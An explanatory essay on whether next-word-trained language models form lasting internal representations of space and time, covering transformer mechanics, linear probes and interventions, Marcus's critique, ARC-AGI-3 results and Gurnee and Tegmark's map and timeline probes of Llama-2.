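# Do language models hold lasting representations of space and time, and can next-word training produce them?

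## What it means for a language model to represent space or time

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions about where a city is or which of two wars came first. Researchers disagree about what inside the program produces those answers. Some cognitive scientists argue that reasoning requires lasting internal representations of basic concepts such as space and time, and that a system trained only to predict the next word will not form them. Other researchers have examined the numbers inside trained models and report finding maps, timelines and game boards. To weigh the two positions, we need some idea of how these models compute and a standard for when a pattern of numbers inside one counts as a representation.

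### How a transformer computes

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines language models this way. After "The capital of Norway is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Oslo".

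Next-word training, called next-token prediction in technical papers, starts with a network of random numbers. The training program feeds it real text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over 300 billion tokens for the Pythia models and 2 trillion for Llama-2, according to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). No step in the procedure refers specifically to latitude or dates. If a network develops an internal map, it does so because the map helps predict words or is a by-product of something else that does.

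A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed after training, whatever text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text using those weights, so they change from text to text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes every token through a stack of layers. A token enters as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model, 8,192 in the largest), and each layer adds to that list twice. Attention reads the lists of the current token and of all the tokens before it, and copies information from one to another. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each token's list by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as

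$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h is the list and h′ is the list after attention has made its addition. The running list is called the residual stream. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who compare the stream to a memory: what one layer adds remains there for later layers unless one of them actively deletes it. Since the components have *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) no other channel to communicate through, the residual stream is the natural place to look for a latitude or a date.

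In a transformer, attention at each token uses only that token and the ones before it. The list of numbers at the fifth token therefore depends only on tokens one to five, and later tokens can read it but not change it. A recurrent network, an older design, carries a single internal state and overwrites it at every word. A transformer has no such state, and according to *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the only memory it can write to while running is its input window.

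The lookup also goes layer by layer, so layer 6 at a new token has access to what earlier tokens held after layer 5, but not to what they computed in layer 30. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, recommended footwear for a river bank and then, when asked about cash machines, answered that the man was highly likely to find one there. According to the paper, the network resolves the word to a river bank only in its deeper layers, so the shallow layers at later tokens still work with an ambiguous word. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but their architecture still allows it.

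Facts that keep changing are harder still. If each new position of a moving object depends on the previous position and the latest word, each update must be computed at least one layer above the last, so the number of layers limits how many updates the model can track. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states this limit formally. Sometimes the network can avoid it by recomputing the answer at each token from everything said so far. For example, "two blocks north, one south, three north" needs only a sum. Otherwise the model can write the current state into the text, where it becomes an ordinary token that every layer can read. The model may still fail to use what it wrote. In a guessing game shown by Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down 42 as its secret number in its working notes, then answered "lower" when the guess was 42.

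### Three senses of "persistent"

With this machinery in view, the demand for "persistent" representations turns out to contain three demands.

A representation can outlast any conversation because it is stored in the model's weights. The model can produce Oslo's latitude today and again next month from the same fixed weights. Barez and colleagues review evidence that the feed-forward blocks hold factual associations of this kind, and some methods change a single fact by editing the weights in those blocks.

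Persistence can also mean that the model keeps track of something through a text and updates it. If a character walks from the kitchen to the garden, the model's next sentence should place her in the garden. Stored geographical facts do not help with this, and it is where the transformer's inability to revise what it computed for earlier tokens matters most.

In the remaining sense, a model represents space or time if it can use the same internal information to answer many different questions. One internal latitude for Oslo could help answer questions about daylight, climate, flight distance and neighbouring capitals, whereas a less general system would memorise a separate answer for each. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest why next-word training might produce this generality. When the model processes a name, it does not yet have the rest of the text, so training favours an activation suited to "any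 future possible context or question". This is an argument about what training rewards, and they present it as an intuition, but it fits the architecture. If the question comes after the name, the model cannot go back and recompute the name's activation to take the question into account.

A representation can have one of these properties without the others. A printed atlas is stored and answers many questions, but it does not track a traveller's location. A model might track a character's location for a page of fiction without having any general scheme of space. An experiment that finds one kind of persistence is therefore not, on its own, evidence for the others.

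### Reading a coordinate with a probe

If a network does hold Oslo's latitude, it holds it somewhere among several thousand unlabelled numbers. A probe is a simple model that researchers fit afterwards in order to find it. They run many place names through the network, record the residual stream at the last token of each name, and search for a weighting of those numbers that yields the latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for a world map and a timeline in Llama-2, used ridge regression:

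$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

Here A has one row for each name and one column for each number in the activation, Y holds the true coordinates, and W holds the probe's weights. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without a penalty like this, a probe with 8,192 adjustable weights for latitude alone could memorise the latitudes of many cities. For the same reason, the score that matters is the one on held-out names, which were not used to fit the probe.

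A toy case with invented activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, and that fitting on other cities gave the weights 20 and 10. The probe multiplies, adds, and predicts a latitude for four cities it has not met (south of the equator counts as negative):

| City | Activation | Predicted latitude | True latitude | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (3, 1) | 70 | 60 | +10 |
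| Rome | (2, −1) | 30 | 42 | −12 |
| Nairobi | (0.2, 1) | 14 | −1 | +15 |
| Sydney | (−2, −0.2) | −42 | −34 | −8 |

The pair (20, 10) is a direction in the space of activations, the one along which predicted latitude rises fastest. To score the probe, researchers compare its squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

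The squared misses add up to 533. Guessing the mean latitude, 16.75 degrees, for every city would give about 5,399. So R² is 1 − 533/5,399, or 0.90. Even with an R² this high, the average miss is 11 degrees, or about 1,250 kilometres. When cities are spread across the globe, predictions can reach an R² of 0.9 and still put a city on the right continent but in the wrong country.

Researchers keep probes simple because a complex probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a sufficiently complex mapping matched even a randomly initialised network to whatever scheme the experimenter had in mind. A simple probe can also score well by memorising which word is which (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called the control task, in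 which researchers fit the same kind of probe to random labels and count only how much better it does on the real ones.

### From reading to use

A successful probe shows that latitude can be computed as a weighted sum of the activation, but not that the network ever computes that sum. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer reading it. The probe may also have constructed latitude from other information. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a network had only a yes-or-no marker for each country, a probe could still place every town at the centre of its country, with the probe rather than the network supplying the geometry.

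A probe can rely on features that have much less effect on the model's output than the features both use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They split the model's activations into many small features and removed some of them. Removing features that the probe and the model both relied on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe weighted flipped it in 6% of cases, and removing random features flipped it in 1%. A probe's score can also fail to show which layers affect the output most. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, scored a perfect 1.000 at all 32 layers, but interventions had their largest effect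 at layer 5.

An intervention means changing an activation and observing whether the output changes as expected. One common version erases what the probe reads. With w for the probe's direction, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the toy case, this changes Oslo from (3, 1) to (0.2, −0.4), and the probe now gives a latitude of zero. A researcher would do this to every city and then ask the model which of two cities lies further north. If its answers get closer to chance while its answers about population stay accurate, the model was using that direction. Another common test is to swap components between cities. The researcher gives Oslo the component that belongs to Sydney and checks whether the model now puts January in Oslo in the summer. A swap is often more informative because it predicts a specific wrong answer, which merely damaging the network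 would seldom produce.

Neither test is conclusive. Erasing latitude may also remove other information, or may leave some of the latitude information in place. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may still use latitude even if its behaviour doesn't change, since a second copy or another pathway can preserve that behaviour.

### Harding's conditions

In machine learning, "representation" often just means "activation", and in that sense every network represents whatever it processes. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter requirements for using the word. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these requirements into tests that researchers can run on a language model. She proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property.

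The activations must carry information about the property. A probe that succeeds on held-out inputs shows this.

The system must use that information to perform its task. To test this, Harding requires an intervention that erases the information without changing other properties, and performance must then worsen in the expected way. For example, a model about to continue "the man with the children" might favour "is" over "are" by 99% to 1%. If erasing grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using grammatical number. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has changed some other property.

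Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The table's entry for Rome shows why this matters in practice. The probe reads a latitude of 30 degrees, but the true value is 42. That error alone doesn't show whether the probe decodes the activation badly or the network represents Rome in the wrong place. Suppose the model's output also puts Rome south of New York, which is at 41 degrees. Harding's test is to shift the activation until probes read the true value. If the model then gives the right order, the error was in the network's representation.

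Not everyone accepts the last condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps information and use but drops this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its purposes. Harding calls the three conditions building blocks rather than a strict definition, and treats the evidence for each as a matter of degree. The disputed condition seems worth keeping for space and time, because mistakes about distances and dates are among the few behaviours that should differ between a model with an internal map and one with memorised answers. Harding's framework addresses what the numbers inside a model do in a given task, and leaves open the old question of whether numbers in a system trained only on text can be about the Earth at all.

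### Why base models give the cleaner test

Current products are poor evidence of what next-word training can produce, however well they answer questions about maps. After next-word training, developers tune a model on further examples and apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a reward for the model's answers. Developers also train many products on images. Barez and colleagues describe studies that trace some features to fine-tuning and others to training on pictures, though they caution that the methods can misclassify an old feature in a new orientation as a new one. If a product held an accurate map of Europe, the map might have come from training on photographs or from reinforcement learning.

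A base model has been trained only to predict the next word, so any representation it holds came from that training. The Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed were base models. The Pythia models are also base models, but they were trained on a public dataset, and their developers released copies from many points during training, so researchers can follow a structure as it forms.

A base model's training text includes encyclopaedia entries that give coordinates and dates outright. Researchers can avoid this by training a small network from scratch on a single kind of sequence, such as the moves of a board game, and making sure that no token describes the board. If the network's activations still represent the board, and the network uses that representation, then next-word training can produce such a structure. Researchers can only find out whether it also does so from ordinary prose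 by studying models trained on ordinary prose, which describes a world far larger than a board and is often vague or false.

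## The argument that reasoning needs lasting concepts of space and time

The argument against leaving concepts of space and time to training predates today's chatbots. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, published in the New York Times, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis (2019) asked engineers to stop refining systems that detect statistical patterns and start building systems that "innately grasp" time, space and causality "from the moment of their assembly".

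Their example of a missing concept of time was a Google search for "Did George Washington own a computer?" Anyone who knows roughly when Washington lived and when computers appeared, and can put both on one timeline, can answer this. None of the first ten results did, and the top one was a news story about a computerised portrait of Martha Washington. Current language models answer questions like this easily, but a right answer doesn't show that a model compared two dates. Texts about Washington mention muskets and plantations but hardly ever computers, which alone might make "no" the more likely word.

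Marcus and Davis also meant facts more basic than dates, such as that an animal's life begins with its birth and ends with its death. While it is alive, an animal always occupies some region of space. Two animals can't ordinarily occupy the same region at once, though they can at different times. Marcus and Davis wrote that nobody has to teach us these facts explicitly and that all our other thinking about the world depends on them.

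Their argument, applied to language models, contains three claims:

- Reasoning requires lasting representations of space, time and similar basics.
- Next-word training does not produce them.
- Engineers should therefore build them in.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, wants systems that "have persistent memory" and understand the physical world, as Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* reports. He doubts that training on text will produce such systems, but he wants machines to learn their model of the world by observing it, rather than have engineers write it. So the conclusion that engineers should build the concepts in also needs the premise that no other kind of training would supply them.

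### Kant and the infants

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that minds come equipped with space and time. He reasoned that nobody could get the idea of space from experience, because perceiving one thing as beside another already means perceiving them in space. He said much the same of time, and called the two "forms of intuition", the forms in which the senses present anything. He classed causality separately, as one of the concepts the understanding uses to organise what the senses deliver.

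Kant was writing about beings that perceive, and it isn't obvious how his argument applies to a program that receives tokens. A transformer's design gives it a minimal form of before and after, since the processing of each token can't use later ones, but the design has no equivalent for space.

The modern evidence comes from infants. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argues that babies start with a few systems of "core knowledge", covering objects, agents, number and geometry. In an experiment she published with Philip Kellman in 1983, four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The researchers then removed the block and showed the babies either a whole rod or two short pieces. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had taken the rod to be one object and found the pieces surprising.

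Whether babies are born with this ability is less clear. Alan Slater and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newborns in 1990, and the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two pieces. Either the ability matures by itself over the first months or babies learn it very quickly from watching things move. Marcus and Davis's remark that nobody explicitly teaches us these assumptions leaves both possibilities open, since children learn a great deal that nobody teaches them.

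Marcus has treated language models as a test of this old dispute. In a passage quoted by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, he called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" and judged that the experiment had so far failed. Locke compared the newborn mind to a blank page. But GPT-2 learned from web pages, while babies see objects move, reach for them and drop them. Its failures might therefore come from missing innate concepts or from missing experience, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

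### From innate concepts to world models

Marcus's requirements for machines have become more specific over the years. In 2019 he and Davis also published *Rebooting AI*, which moves from general concepts to the understanding of particular situations. One of its examples is a passage from the children's novel *Farmer Boy*, in which a boy called Almanzo speaks to a Mr Thompson, who slaps his pockets and shouts. The reader builds a mental record of the people, the wallet, the events and how they relate, and revises it with each sentence. Tracking a situation through a text in this way requires more than a general grasp of space. Marcus (2020) wrote that without such understanding there was "no hope of achieving robust intelligence". The word "robust" narrows the claim to systems that keep working on unfamiliar problems, so a system without this understanding might still reason well some of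 the time.

In October 2023 Marcus responded to Gurnee and Tegmark's report of a world map and a timeline inside Llama-2. He had little doubt about their measurements but rejected their conclusion, because he thought numbers correlated with location were not the same as a model of location. In his view, a model must be usable for other purposes, such as navigation or computer graphics, and must support inferences on questions nobody has asked before. He doubted that a language model could use a map of an invented country to work out whether a traveller must cross one kingdom to reach another. He also conjectured that ChatGPT could not reliably count the white bishops 37 moves into a game of chess. Davis doubted that the network would use the positions Gurnee and Tegmark had recovered, some of which were in the Atlantic, to estimate distances.

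*Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (Marcus, June 2025) defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some part of the world. Marcus's examples include a video game's record of where each character is and what the hero is carrying, and a database of people and their addresses. He also mentions the ant. A foraging ant wanders in loops and then heads straight home, because it keeps a running estimate of its position and updates it as it walks, a method navigators call dead reckoning.

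"Updatable" in this definition means persistence in the sense of tracking a changing situation. "Stable" also requires consistent answers, such as a database would give even if an entry were wrong. Marcus uses the example of his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor. ChatGPT described Shearer as British, although the first page of his Wikipedia entry gives Los Angeles as his birthplace and thousands of other pages discuss where he grew up. Marcus writes that on another day ChatGPT may say he is American, depending on small details of the context.

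Other researchers define the term differently. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several definitions, including one under which representations must preserve the causal structure of an environment only as far as the agent's tasks require. Under that definition, a program that predicts text would need much less geography than a ship's navigator. Google DeepMind researchers have used a still less demanding definition, a function that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Nothing inside the function has to correspond to lasting objects. Marcus suspects that such functions will not be enough for general intelligence. He also concedes that perhaps any sort of model would fit the DeepMind definition if "state" is read broadly enough.

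### Does reasoning need them?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that much intelligent behaviour did not need lasting concepts of space and time. According to Quanta Magazine, he had given up on world models completely by the late 1980s, holding that "the world is its own best model". In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he described robots made of layers of simple behaviour, each connecting sensors almost directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places it could see. The layers had no central map, so if a chair moved, the robot sensed it in its new place and had no stored position to correct.

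This works while the chair is in view. Brooks was writing about very simple intelligence, roughly the level of insects, but insects are a difficult case for him. In 1981, Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan showed that if they moved a desert ant that was about to head home, it walked the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the original spot, then searched for its nest where it ended up. The ant was following an internal record of its position rather than cues from its surroundings. This also meets the disputed condition in Harding's account of representation, since the record was wrong and the ant acted on it.

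Brooks's argument therefore does not remove the need for a lasting record of things out of sight, and questions about Oslo or 1789 are always about such things. But it suggests that the record does not have to be inside the reasoner. A person doing long multiplication on paper writes down most of the intermediate results and looks them up when needed.

Another reply accepts that reasoners have world models but disputes how good those models are. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, thinks that people have messy patterns of thought which, on a good day, approximate a world model. He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had used against GPT-3. The child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He also cites interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always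 snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen.

Alexander concludes that formal reasoning grows out of something simpler, perhaps the prediction of patterns in increasingly abstract layers, and that a language model might develop it the same way. He is about 50% confident in this. Some of his evidence is thin, since one child is a small sample and Luria's peasant may have understood the puzzle but declined to answer it. But his point does weaken the common inference that a system that makes an absurd mistake has no model of the world, because by that test many people would have none either.

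Marcus would probably not dispute this. In his 2025 essay, he accepts that world models can be inaccurate and incomplete, and insists only that they be stable. People forget things and contradict themselves, but they seldom change their account of where an old friend grew up because someone rephrased the question. On the evidence so far, the claim that reasoning needs lasting representations holds up in a modest form. Reasoning about absent places and times requires some record of them, but that record may be rough, and part of it may be on paper.

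### What would refute the claim about next-word training

Marcus states this claim very strongly, writing in 2025 that language models "never induce" proper models of anything. In the same essay he mentions one result he considers solid, an internal board in a network trained on the game Othello, and says that nobody has systematically found anything comparable elsewhere. His claim therefore has a strong and a weaker version. The strong version is that next-word training cannot produce a world model, which a single well-tested example refutes, however small the world. A board game does not refute the weaker version, that next-word training does not produce a world model from ordinary text about anything as large as a planet.

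Much of Marcus's evidence consists of mistakes. For example, ChatGPT correctly explains that a queen may not jump over a knight and then, in a game, jumps a queen over a knight. Failures in finished products are better evidence about next-word training than successes are, because a system that fails even after much further tuning probably didn't have the ability before the tuning. But a model can make a mistake even when its representation is correct. In a technical note, Marcus himself cites Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models can encode simple propositions faithfully and still fail to report them faithfully. A chess model could likewise represent the board correctly and still choose an illegal move.

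The tests that matter therefore look inside a base model as well as at its answers. Each of Marcus's requirements gives researchers something to look for:

| Requirement | Would count against Marcus | Would count in his favour |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | A probe recovers places or dates for names outside its fitting set, better than word associations alone allow | The probe only recovers which words occur together |
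| Stable | Differently worded questions draw on the same internal value and get the same answer | The value, or the answer, changes with the wording |
| Updatable | After a sentence moves a character, the activations give her new place | The old place lingers, or both places show up at once |
| Usable on new questions | Changing the value changes several kinds of answer in the predicted way | Changing it has no effect, or alters a single stock phrase |

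A base model could pass some rows and fail others, as a printed atlas would, since it never updates.

The table leaves out Marcus's frequent demand for "explicit" models. He complains that one cannot point to the place in a network that holds everything it has learned about Mr Thompson, as one can in a database. If an explicit model has to look like a database, no ordinary neural network could have one, and the claim about training would be true by definition. Brains would fail this test too, since nobody can point to the place in a reader's brain that holds what they know about Mr Thompson. It seems fairer to judge a representation by the information it carries and how the network uses it.

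### Should engineers build them in?

Six months before the article by Marcus and Davis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He found the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision across seventy years of AI research. Researchers built in what they knew about the subject. This helped for a while and pleased them, but general methods of search and learning overtook their systems as computers became faster. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the lesson as the tendency of brute-force computation to beat attempts to recreate human thinking from scratch.

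Sutton's essay lists space among the things that engineers should stop building into their systems, along with objects, multiple agents and symmetries. The list is close to Spelke's inventory of what infants know. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down, and that programmers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover those contents for itself.

The early history supports him. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, could determine whether a pyramid would support a block because its programmer had given it a model of a small world of tabletop objects. According to Quanta Magazine, such handcrafted models could not scale up to more realistic settings. Marcus and Davis granted in 2019 that building in the basic assumptions was a significant challenge and that few people were trying.

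Sutton and Marcus both use chess as an example. Stockfish, the leading chess program, uses a neural network to judge positions, but it has a conventional representation of the board and ordinary code that generates the legal moves. Nobody has found it worthwhile to make Stockfish learn where the pieces are. But the rules of chess are exact and fill only a few pages, so programmers can write all of them down. Nobody has equally exact rules for kitchens, or for the order of events in a novel. Building in knowledge of a domain seems to be worthwhile where people already have an exact description of it, which they lack for everyday space and time.

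Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from a few fields, and it could fail in another. It is also about learning in general, so it gives no reason to think that text contains enough information to learn spatial concepts from, or that predicting words is the right way to extract it.

### What the results of 2026 show

The benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) comes close to testing the dispute directly. It consists of 135 small puzzle games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and limited the games to what they call Core Knowledge priors: objects that persist when hidden, simple geometry such as inside and outside, basic physics, and agents with goals. Their list closely follows Spelke's research programme.

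Scoring depends on how many moves a player needs. If a capable human finishes a level in *h* moves and the system takes *a*, the level earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so a system that needs 100 moves where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Members of the public with no special training could solve every game. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by any AI system was 0.50%.

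Soon afterwards, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays from two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the most common failure "true local effect, false world model". One game illustrates Marcus's argument well. Opus had worked out by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to copy the target picture by rotating the container before pouring.

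By September, OpenAI's newest model, Astra, had scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its move, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% under the same conditions, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra reached 99.9% with a second harness, built around OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations.

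From one turn to the next, the standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI had already found that retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Much of the improvement on these games came from letting the system keep what it had already worked out.

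Astra's notes are very close to what Marcus defined. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction of travel. Astra rewrote such notes as the game went on and used them to plan its moves. On the day of the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He said the key unknown is how robust the ability is.

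If Astra reasons its way through these games, either it has representations of space and time or such reasoning doesn't need them. The notes make the first much more plausible. One could still deny that Astra reasons, and a lab could in principle have trained it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour code without having seen it in the prompt. But the 62.7% score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps private and designed to differ from the public ones. The games are still tidy, with fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

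Marcus therefore has some support for his view that explicit, updatable records help a system reason, but less for his proposal to build them in. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra devised its notation during play, and no engineer supplied a module for space or time. OpenAI has published little about how the system works, so this could be wrong.

The result shows very little about next-word training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. The notes are also text, and writing the state down avoids the transformer's limit on successive internal updates. Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness with its reasoning setting at "none", but it could presumably still write notes in its replies.

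The evidence on base models favours Marcus's view. ARC Prize reports that, as of March 2026, the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in its series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. A person needs about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC Prize concludes that base models can only memorise patterns from their training data and interpolate between them. But the low scores could also have another explanation, since a base model might represent objects and positions well but have too few layers to apply a rule several times. Both explanations predict the same wrong grid, but only the second predicts that a probe should find the objects in the model's activations and that intervening on them should change the answer.

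## Reading a world map and a timeline out of Llama-2

The current dispute began in October 2023, when Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to Llama-2 and plotted the probes' outputs as a map of the world. Each dot was a place left out of the fitting, and the dots formed recognisable continents. In the first version of the abstract, as Marcus quotes it, they claimed that language models learn "literal world models". In the version presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they claimed only "basic ingredients of a world model", and the dispute is roughly about the difference between these two claims.

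### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three lists of things with dates. The world list comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. It includes only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, because a model is unlikely to have learned where an obscure place is. The United States list adds counties, cities and postcodes, and the New York list comes from the city government's register of schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The first dated list contains historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, the second contains songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and the third contains New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

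They probed each name at its last token, usually with no text before the name. The last token is the first point at which the network has processed the whole name. After "New" alone, the place could still be New York, New Delhi or New Zealand.

The drawback of this choice is that the probe could have scored well just by recognising a state or province, since about a quarter of the world names ended in one, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reworded these names, for example as "Iowa's Dallas County". This helps, but attention can still copy information from "Iowa" to the last token. They also used all works by the same creator either to fit the probe or to test it, since otherwise it could date one Queen song from another.

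They fitted a separate probe at every layer of the three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and of six smaller Pythia models. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 was far ahead of Pythia, probably because it had trained on much more text. These are the scores on held-out names, 60% of the way through the layers:

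| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear probe | 70B, linear probe | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

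The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical error as a share of the spread in the true values. For the world, the typical error is 30% of the spread, which is small enough to tell continents apart. For New York it is 80%, so the probe does only slightly better than placing every school and bridge at the centre of the city. If the headlines were spread evenly over their decade, the typical error would be about a year and a half.

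The nonlinear probe was a small network with 256 hidden units. It could have recovered coordinates stored in a complicated form, but on the 70B model it gained at most 0.015 over the linear probe and did slightly worse on three of the six datasets. A weighted sum of the activations therefore gets nearly all the information they hold about place and date. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on regularities in how people use words.

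Gurnee and Tegmark also tried changing the prompts. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, as one would expect if the network works out a place's location whether or not it is asked to. Writing the names in capitals lowered the scores, probably because capitals split a name into unfamiliar tokens. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them further, by more than the researchers expected. Marcus requires a world model to be stable, and a location that becomes harder to read after a few random tokens is less stable than an entry in a database.

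### A map or a list of countries?

If the network only marked which country each place is in, a probe could still draw a coarse map by computing latitude as

$$\hat y = \sum_c \bar y_c\, m_c$$

where m is 1 for the country the place is in and 0 for all others, and ȳ is that country's average latitude, which the probe learned from the researchers' coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the data used to fit the probe. If those data contain no French towns, the marker for France never varies, so the ridge penalty leaves its weight at zero. The probe would then place French towns near the average position of the towns it was fitted on. If the network represents the positions of towns on a scale that all countries share, a probe fitted on other countries should also locate French towns.

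To score the test they used proximity error. For each place, they took the true location and counted how many other places had predictions closer to it than the place's own prediction. Proximity error is that count as a fraction of all the places, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

$$\mathrm{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, j : d(\hat y_j, y_i) < d(\hat y_i, y_i) \,\}$$

Proximity error reflects that a 500-kilometre miss matters more on the crowded American east coast than in Siberia. But it can be zero even when predictions are far off. In the earlier toy case with Oslo, Rome, Nairobi and Sydney, the probe missed by 11 degrees on average, yet all four cities have a proximity error of zero because no other city's prediction falls closer to each city's true latitude than its own.

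For the 70B model, the average errors were:

| Block held out | Rest of the block in the fitting data | Whole block held out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for held-out countries more than doubles but stays well below chance, so country markers alone can't explain the map. In plots of the predictions, these countries lie in roughly the right direction from the centre of the data, but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees.

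They acknowledge that the result could also arise without a detailed map, because the network might have markers for larger regions as well, such as "in South America" or "Spanish-speaking". These markers would still let the probe place Peruvian towns in South America when Peru is held out. A stricter test would check positions within Peru, such as whether the probe places Lima west of Cusco. The New York result is discouraging here, because the probe is close to guessing when a borough is held out.

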